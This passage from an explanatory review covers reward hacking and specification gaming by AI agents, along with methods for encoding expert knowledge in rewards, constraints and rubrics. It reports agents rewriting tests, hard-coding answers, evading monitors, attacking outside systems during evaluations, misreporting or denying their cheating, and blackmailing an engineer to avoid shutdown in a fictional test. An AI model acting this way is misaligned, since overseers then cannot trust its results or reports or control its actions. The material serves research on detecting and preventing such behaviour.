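The method still uses knowledge about the task. Beigi and colleagues checked the auditor's examples of genuine answers against a separate measure of success for each task. For coding, where the incentive to game the tests was strong, substantial gaming remained.

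### Unit tests and METR's experiment of 2025

A coding agent may be able to pass unit tests without solving the problem, even though flattery doesn't affect a test's result. Agents have done this by changing the tests, finding the stored answers, or writing code that recognises the test cases. An agent with access to the files used to score it has more ways to cheat than a model that only writes text.

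METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of advanced AI systems, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on one set of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on a second set, in which the model could see the whole scoring function. METR thinks seeing the function may both make cheating easier and bring the idea to mind, though the second set may also have been harder.

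METR then took a task on which o3 usually cheated and added different instructions to the prompt, with 20 runs for each. It counted how often the model's first response described a plan to reward hack. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results:

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to reward hack |
|---|---|
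| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs, a result of 80% is compatible with a true rate between about 56% and 94%, so the differences between the rows could be due to chance. Still, none of these instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

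Confusion about what people wanted does not fully explain o3's cheating. METR showed o3 one of its own plans to cheat and asked whether it followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. But on some other tasks, it consistently answered that its actions were acceptable. The CoastRunners agent that drove in circles had no concept of a race, so its behaviour needs a different explanation from o3's.

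### The benchmarks of May 2026

Two benchmarks published in May 2026 compared many models under the same conditions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models realistic tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. Each task had an honest solution, but the files also offered shortcuts. The prompt did not mention cheating. A program that the model could not access recomputed the correct answer, and a rule-based program searched the record of the model's actions for exploits. A run could therefore count as both correct and exploitative.

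The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same available shortcuts:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
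| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, although the increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable on their own. A typical honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones. Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits when honest work becomes much more complicated than the shortcut. Exploits also became more common as the chain of tasks grew longer, with a sharp rise at five steps. The fifth step is the first whose result the agent cannot check for itself.

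In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) test for specification gaming in eight settings, five of which do not involve code. In one of those five, a customer-service agent has to send every customer a link for rating its performance, and the test measures whether it leaves the link out more often for angry customers. In another, an assistant sorts its user's emails, one of which recommends replacing the assistant with a better one. All the leading models they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least.

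Both benchmarks link the behaviour to reinforcement learning. Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining but differ in later training. The exploit rate was 0.6% for V3, which learned mainly from examples, and 13.9% for R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models with versions that had received further reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the further-trained version had a higher rate of gaming, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training used coding problems.

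These pairs do not fully isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's two models differ in all of their later training, and some of the earlier models in the other study could not game the complicated tasks because they were too weak to finish them. The Claude models had low gaming rates even though Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, so the rest of the training evidently matters.

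### Why some instructions work better than others

Instructions not to cheat worked better in tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues than in METR's. The instructions reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low, and almost eliminated it in a setting where the model recorded sales. The two studies used different models and different instructions. METR asked in general terms for honest work, whereas Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named the exploit, such as sending the rating link only to some customers. The team points out that developers would not normally know every possible exploit, so such instructions would probably help less in practice.

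Changing the task environment can reduce exploits without relying on the model's cooperation. Thaman restricted the agents' access to files, protected the scoring code and checked each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). These changes worked against current models' exploits, but Thaman expects more capable models to find subtler ones. Rogero describes how the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked some commands that gave access to a code-sharing site, and the agents tried others to get around the block.

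### Gray Swan's tracker

The newest measurements come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It tests 20 models for reward hacking by giving agents ordinary tasks and measuring the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 task environments, with five repeats of each variant.

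The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But models from the same company can differ widely, as another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in only 8.0% of runs.

Gray Swan's figures are not comparable with Thaman's because Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly, to include crossing a boundary that the agent should respect as well as interfering with the score. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether each case should count as cheating.

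### Do more capable models cheat more?

The studies disagree on whether greater capability makes models cheat more often. Rogero collects results from the coding-tool company Cursor and from the benchmarks ImpossibleBench and SpecBench. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested coding agents on 154 hard programming problems. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating attempts in its tests of hacking skills.

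| Study | Tasks | Rate in more capable or newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Repairing real software | Generally higher, except for GPT models |
| ImpossibleBench | Coding tasks that only an exploit can pass | Generally higher, except for Claude models |
| SpecBench | Long coding projects | Lower |
| Gabor and colleagues | Hard programming problems | No significant trend over time, but falling among Anthropic's reasoning models |
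| AISI | Cybersecurity | No clear trend |

Task difficulty probably explains part of the disagreement. A more capable model can solve more problems honestly, so it has less reason to cheat on a fixed benchmark. Gabor and colleagues warn that a falling cheating rate may mean only that cheating has moved to harder problems. When no honest solution exists, as in ImpossibleBench, greater capability can only help a model find the exploit.

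Gabor and colleagues found that coding agents hard-coded answers to test cases much more often when the tests were faulty. In nine of their problems, the tests contradicted the instructions or accepted only one of several right answers. Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers in four of these nine problems, but in only 0.7% of the other 145. Google's agent did so in two of the nine and in none of the rest.

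Training also differs between companies, and AISI thinks this affects cheating more than raw ability does. Every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. Its figures are lower limits because the monitor can miss cases. When AISI asked the models about their behavior, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often had not mentioned the cheating in their written reasoning either. In Thaman's study, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was more efficient. A monitor reading only the reasoning could miss the other 28%.

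There is stronger evidence that exploits become more elaborate. Rogero traces a progression from simple loopholes to multi-step attempts to recover hidden answers. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on tests. AISI describes a task that a set-up mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. Cheating can therefore become more dangerous even if its rate stays constant.

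### Reward-seeking

A model can exploit a grader through a habit it learned in training, such as skipping difficult tests, without thinking about the grader. It can also work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about the grader, whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Such a model may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

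In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text next to the request indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Written reasoning is not a dependable measure, because a model can act on a belief without stating it. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed the beliefs themselves and watched what happened to behaviour. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a certain way of writing code, f, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

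grader gap = (how often the first copy uses f) − (how often the second copy uses f).

If the first copy used f in 70% of its programs and the second in 25%, for example, the gap would be 45 percentage points in the grader's favour. The design needs the opposing authority because, if the documents described only the grader's preference, a model might adopt it on the assumption that users wanted the same thing, or because the documents had drawn attention to it.

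Højmark and colleagues applied this test to several stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late stages, while the gap between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed small. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

The same pattern appeared in two tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The result was similar in the second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

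To check the measure, the team applied it to models with known tendencies. One open model had a gap of 33 points on a coding style, while a version that other researchers had trained to reward hack had a gap of 86. The gap changed much less for a second model, which had learned to reward hack less strongly. The team also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom the model was trained to please each time.

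The main result comes from a single training run that did not include the safety training a released model receives. Anthropic's reports on its own models offer related evidence. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Anthropic also reported that a later model, Fable 5, increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its task environment for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour.

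Correcting spurious features one at a time works less well when a model seeks reward. A model that has learned to write long answers may stop when developers correct the reward for length, but a reward-seeking model would look for whatever the corrected grader rewards. It might also do well on an honesty test because it recognises that the test rewards honesty, so a good result would not show how it behaves when nobody is grading.

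More varied training often helps against shortcuts tied to one dataset, but it might not help against reward-seeking, and could even make it more likely. A trick that works in only one task environment gets no reward in the others, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can increase reward in all of them.

### Effects on other behaviour

Learning to game one grader can change how a model behaves elsewhere. When Beigi and colleagues trained their hacker model only to game coding tests, its sycophancy also rose by 22.5%.

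A 2025 Anthropic study found more serious effects. Rogero reports that models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Later training on human preferences removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. Thaman describes the study more cautiously, saying it shows that such effects can appear in some evaluations and that certain measures reduce them.

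METR warns that penalising cheating whenever a monitor detects it also rewards cheating that the monitor misses, and cites experiments in which models learned to evade the monitor. It suggests instead using the monitor to find faults in the scoring, and then fixing those faults.

Anthropic had more success with "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. The model then learns to exploit the grader as a way of following instructions, and the habit spreads less to other behaviour. According to Rogero, researchers do not fully understand why this works and have found gaps in the method, and Anthropic recommends it only alongside other defences.

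## How is expert knowledge built into rewards, constraints and rubrics?

Reward shaping, such as the partial rewards in the Lego task, can help a program learn but can also change which behaviour scores best. One form of shaping provably avoids that side effect.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

In this form, the designer gives each state s of the task a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the usual reward plus a bonus of

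γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, the discount factor, is how much a reward keeps of its value for each step of delay. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that every policy that is best with this bonus is also best without it, and vice versa.

The reason is that the bonuses cancel along any path. If γ is below 1, a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects

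[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The total depends only on where the agent starts and therefore cannot change how policies rank against each other.

An invented example with γ = 1 shows the difference from a plain bonus for progress. An agent moves from A to B to C. From C, it can step to a goal worth 100 points or go back to A. It loses 1 point per step. The potentials of A, B and C are 0, 3 and 6.

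| Step | Usual reward | Plain bonus for progress | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| B to C | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| C back to A | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| Whole lap | −3 | +6 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, each lap earns a net 3 points, so the agent always does better by taking another lap before going to the goal. With the potential-based bonus, a lap loses 3 points, as it did before shaping. When γ is 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state, so that total rewards are finite.

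Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem describe a case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields regrow found the same kind of loop. With a potential based on the enemy's remaining strength, they would have lost the reward as the shields recovered.

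Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary unless the designer knows more about the task. Any other added bonus can make a worse policy look best in some task.

The ideal potential is the total reward that the best policy would collect from each state, because the agent would then only need to look one step ahead. Experts can often estimate this total. In one of the original experiments, an agent crossed a grid where each move went the intended way 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gave a rough estimate of the number of steps left, and the potential was the negative of that estimate. Such potentials substantially shortened learning.

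In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora showed that an agent with this bonus learns exactly as if it had started with the potentials as its estimates of how good each state is. The expert's knowledge therefore acts as an initial guess that the agent can correct through experience.

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy but doesn't guarantee faster learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the benefit depends on the agent's initial estimates and the task's own rewards, and that shifting the potentials by a constant can increase it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports little gain in learning speed on a simulated humanoid robot, although the potential-based bonuses were easier to tune because their size mattered less. Shaping also doesn't correct a wrong reward, because it preserves whatever policy is best under the reward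 the designer started with.

### Constraints and penalties

Expert knowledge often concerns what a system must not do. Designers can express it as a penalty, in which case training maximises

average reward − λ × average cost,

or as a constraint, in which case training maximises

average reward, provided that average cost ≤ d.

For a delivery robot, the cost might be the number of collisions per trip. Suppose the penalty λ is 10 points per collision, and driving fast earns 15 extra points per trip but causes one extra collision. The robot still gains 5 points per trip by driving fast, so the penalty does not prevent it. A limit of 0.01 collisions per trip rules out driving fast, however many points it earns.

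For a given task, there is often a λ that leads to the same policy as the constraint, and many training methods search for it by raising λ while the system exceeds the limit. But the right value depends on how much reward the system can gain by breaking the rule. If fast delivery became worth 25 points, a λ of 20 that used to work would fail, while the limit of 0.01 would still match what the designers intended.

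Constraints also have gaps. A limit on the average number of collisions allows a robot to drive recklessly on one trip in a hundred, and it gives the robot no reason to reduce collisions below the limit. The measured number of collisions is also a proxy for the real number, so a robot could meet the limit by disabling its collision sensor. Designers can only constrain harms they have thought of in advance.

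### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent meant to protect against harms its designer did not think of. The agent treats its reward as evidence about what the designer wants, given the situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If w* is the true reward and w̃ the stated one, then

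P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training),

where β is how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each possible true reward, given the stated one. Two rewards that agree on everything in the training environment fit the evidence equally well, even if they disagree about something that never appeared there.

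The experiment used a grid called Lavaland. The designer wanted a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and wrote a reward for a training map of dirt and grass. The test map also contained lava, which had not appeared in training, so the stated reward gave the robot no information about whether lava was good, bad or harmless.

The robot can be uncertain about the reward and still take risks. Suppose that crossing lava saves 3 points in steps, and that lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points. Lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises the expected reward will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot score each path by the least favourable plausible reward and choose the path with the highest score. Crossing could then lose 10 points to save 3, so the robot takes the longer way round.

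The same method dealt with a spurious feature. In a second version, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain throughout training, but on the test map some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that followed the stated reward literally could head for these squares. The cautious robot accounted for the possibility that the designer had meant to base the reward on either sensor, and went to a target that both sensors identified.

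In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements of each square and had no feature for lava. It still mostly avoided lava when the reward was a direct function of the measurements. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which hid that the lava was new.

Designers using this method don't have to list every harm, which Marklund and colleagues' result on the size of a safe proxy suggests would often be impossible. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they suggest that it should ask the designer in such cases. The method also requires the possible rewards to include one close to the true reward, and the experiments used small grids and rewards that were simple weighted sums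 of features.

A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats each one as evidence about the reward they intend. Designers found this easier than writing one reward that worked in all of them, and the resulting behaviour was better.

### Rubrics as rewards

For open-ended questions in medicine, law or science, experts can more easily say what a good answer contains than write a formula for its quality. A rubric is a list of such criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics with 7 to 20 criteria per question to train a language model. Another language model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

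Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. In a second version, which did best overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark.

They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. In one comparison they trained on 3,500 of its questions and tested on 1,000 others:

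| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a language model, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a language model, with reference answers | 35.9% |

Expert knowledge helped, but it worked about as well when a language model extracted it from good answers as when physicians wrote the criteria themselves. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, marking with a rubric gave a relative gain of up to 7% over marking without one.

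The science gain is more secure than the medical one because the science questions have known answers. GPT-4o-mini judged the medical answers in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have scored well on the test too.

For *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) worked with legal experts to divide the quality of an answer into style, content (the parties, facts, statutes and decision) and the chain of reasoning. The experts drew on their knowledge and on errors they found in models' answers. Training on preferences derived from these criteria improved all three.

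But the expert criteria did not clearly beat a general-purpose reward model. On style, they picked the better text 79.0% of the time, compared with 78.5% for the general model. In tests of choosing the answer with the best legal content, the rubric raised the average score from 49.6 to 60.3, a reward model trained on the rubric's scores raised it to 66.3, and the general model raised it to 68.0.

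### How models gamed the rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the researchers behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, examines how training with rubrics goes wrong. The researchers trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger judge, and checked the results with three leading models from different companies. At regular intervals, they counted how often the training judge had just begun to mark a criterion as met while all three checkers disagreed with it.

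With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion, when it only implied the required point, or when it made a related point instead. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes an extreme form of this error, in which judges still give credit after the required information has been deleted from the answer.

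A better judge does not help if the rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

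Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' weighting is a cause. About 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted material. Experts can list what an answer should include far more easily than every way it could mislead. HealthBench's physician-written criteria were less lopsided, at 76% and 22%. The evidence for this cause is correlational, and each setting had only one training run.

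*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, tests a different cause by changing how the criteria combine. Its medical results for a small model, Qwen3-4B, separate coverage, which is the score on detailed criteria for each question, from appropriateness, which is the score on physicians' criteria kept out of training:

| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) | Coverage | Appropriateness |
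|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Grouped criteria with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When a rubric score is a weighted sum, an answer can miss an essential criterion and still score well by meeting easier ones. Suppose a rubric has one essential, two important and two optional criteria, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used (1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 respectively). An answer that misses only the essential criterion, such as a requirement to tell the user to call an ambulance, still scores (1.4 + 0.6)/3.0 = 0.67. If the essential and important criteria count only when all of them are met, the same answer scores 0.6/3.0 = 0.2.

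Even before training, the weighted-sum reward favored naming more items over keeping the key advice. In the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. The model trained on this reward answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters. The answer failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

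Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. The full method also adds a failure clause to each group, such as "delays urgent care", which cancels the group's credit regardless of the rest of the answer. The clause acts as a constraint rather than a penalty, but only within its group, because the groups' scores are still added together. Even with the repair, appropriateness stayed well below its level before training. An AI judge, not clinicians, measured both scores.

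The problem also depends on the subject. In creative and practical writing, judges who saw no rubric almost always preferred the model trained on the weighted sum.

Another repair, from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to remove a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks the rubric for faults before training starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested ways of detecting gaming by planting known biases in a judge, so they could see when a model began to exploit them.

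### The legal models that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward based only on the outward signs of expertise. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was right.

On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% before training to 7.2% afterwards, mainly because the trained model rarely answered in the required form. The share of answers in that form fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Accuracy among those answers rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but the second figure is based on only about 35 answers.

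Sahoo and Shenk describe this as strategic abstention, and prove that a reward of this kind never favours a short, committed answer over a long, evasive one. Much of the result has a simpler explanation. The model could write at most 256 tokens, but the reward kept rising up to about 308 words, and the instructions asked for the answer at the end. As the text grew to fill the limit, the answer was often cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations without testing the trained model with a higher limit. They also ran the training only once.

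Either way, the model gamed the reward, and a little legal knowledge would have helped. Asking the model to give its answer first would have kept the answer within the limit. Rewarding only citations that exist in a database of cases would have removed the incentive to invent them. A format check could not remove that incentive, because every case name it examined after training passed.

Expert criteria can include signals similar to these three features, even though no lawyer would have chosen these three as a rubric. Cai and colleagues' style score measures how closely an answer's vocabulary, sentence lengths and phrases match those of real Chinese court documents. A model could imitate that style without reasoning any better. They score content and reasoning separately, so style alone cannot earn full marks.

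### Teaching reasons instead of cases

A rubric specifies which answers score well, but not why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training on good behaviour with training on the reasons for it. At Anthropic, they tested a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

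Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, all showing the assistant behaving well, reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on test-like cases did not improve the results of separate automated audits, so a developer who relied on the test would have wrongly believed the problem was solved.

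Training generalised better with a different set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Training on these examples matched the best test results with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and gave the best overall result on the audit. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to better fit the constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

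Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found further evidence that examples alone do not determine what a model learns. They trained models on documents discussing a statement of intended behaviour before showing them examples. Two models shown identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which statement their documents discussed. Like the dataset with two causal stories, the examples fitted more than one rule, and the documents supplied the information needed to choose between them.

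Most of these experiments trained models to imitate text instead of rewarding them, and they used older Claude models. They do not show that the effects of teaching reasons would last under strong pressure from a reward that favours something else, although Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements lasted through Anthropic's usual reinforcement learning.

### The case against built-in knowledge

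Many researchers doubt that building in expert knowledge helps in the long run. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton argued this from 70 years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built systems around what people knew about the subject. This helped at first but later held progress back, and general methods that used more computation for search and learning eventually outperformed them.

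A reward or constraint based on what experts consider good play could rule out moves they would not expect. The best-known evidence is AlphaGo's move 37 in Go. It was a "shoulder hit", which players learn to make on the third or fourth line from the edge, but the program played it on the fifth. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who led the project, recalling that some players thought the person placing the stones had made a mistake.

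Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself. Over 40 days of training it rediscovered the joseki, the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, and then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Top players now study these new sequences.

Experts can also be poor at writing rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth and colleagues (2023) studied how practitioners replace a rare reward for success with more frequent rewards, which they adjust until the system learns. Their computer experiments showed that a reward tuned for one learning algorithm and its settings can work badly with another. The experts they observed overfitted their rewards in the same way. Many also judged each action in isolation, although the algorithms maximise total reward over time. As a result, a bonus meant to encourage progress can lead a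 system to go in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly.

### Knowing the goal and knowing the route

One reply is that Sutton's argument concerns knowledge of how to reach a goal, and that designers still have to know what the goal is. AlphaGo Zero learned without human openings, but people gave it the rules of Go and an exact definition of winning. Extra computation could improve its play because every game was scored correctly. When the score is flawed, a system given extra computation tends to find the flaw.

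Several examples fit this distinction between knowledge of the route and knowledge of the goal. The bonus for riding towards the destination was knowledge of the route, and it did harm because it became part of the cyclist's objective. A potential-based bonus uses the same knowledge without changing the objective. The hints that experts gave AlphaEvolve were also about the route, and they were safe because an independent score still measured whether they had worked. The target range for logP in molecule design was knowledge of the goal, and no amount of searching for higher scores would have revealed it.

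Booth and colleagues' findings only partly fit this pattern. Tuning a reward to one algorithm is a problem with knowledge of how to reach the goal. But their experts knew the goal and still wrote rewards that expressed a different one, so knowing the goal is not enough to write a reward that expresses it.

Rubrics are harder to classify. A criterion such as "mentions staying hydrated" describes a common feature of good answers, which is neither the goal nor a way to reach it. When a language model derives the criteria from a reference answer, it turns one way of answering well into the target. The physicians' requirement that an emergency referral be easy to find is much closer to the goal, and the trained models failed this kind of criterion.

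The distinction doesn't hold when people care how a result is reached. Any legal way to win at Go is as good as any other, but a court's decision has to follow from valid reasoning, and an AI agent that finishes its task by blackmailing an engineer has not done what anyone wanted. In such cases, a convention that looks like an inefficient habit may be a safeguard whose purpose nobody wrote down. The fusion controller that strained the reactor's coils had found an unconventional solution, as AlphaGo had, and the physicists could tell it was a bad one only because they knew the machine.
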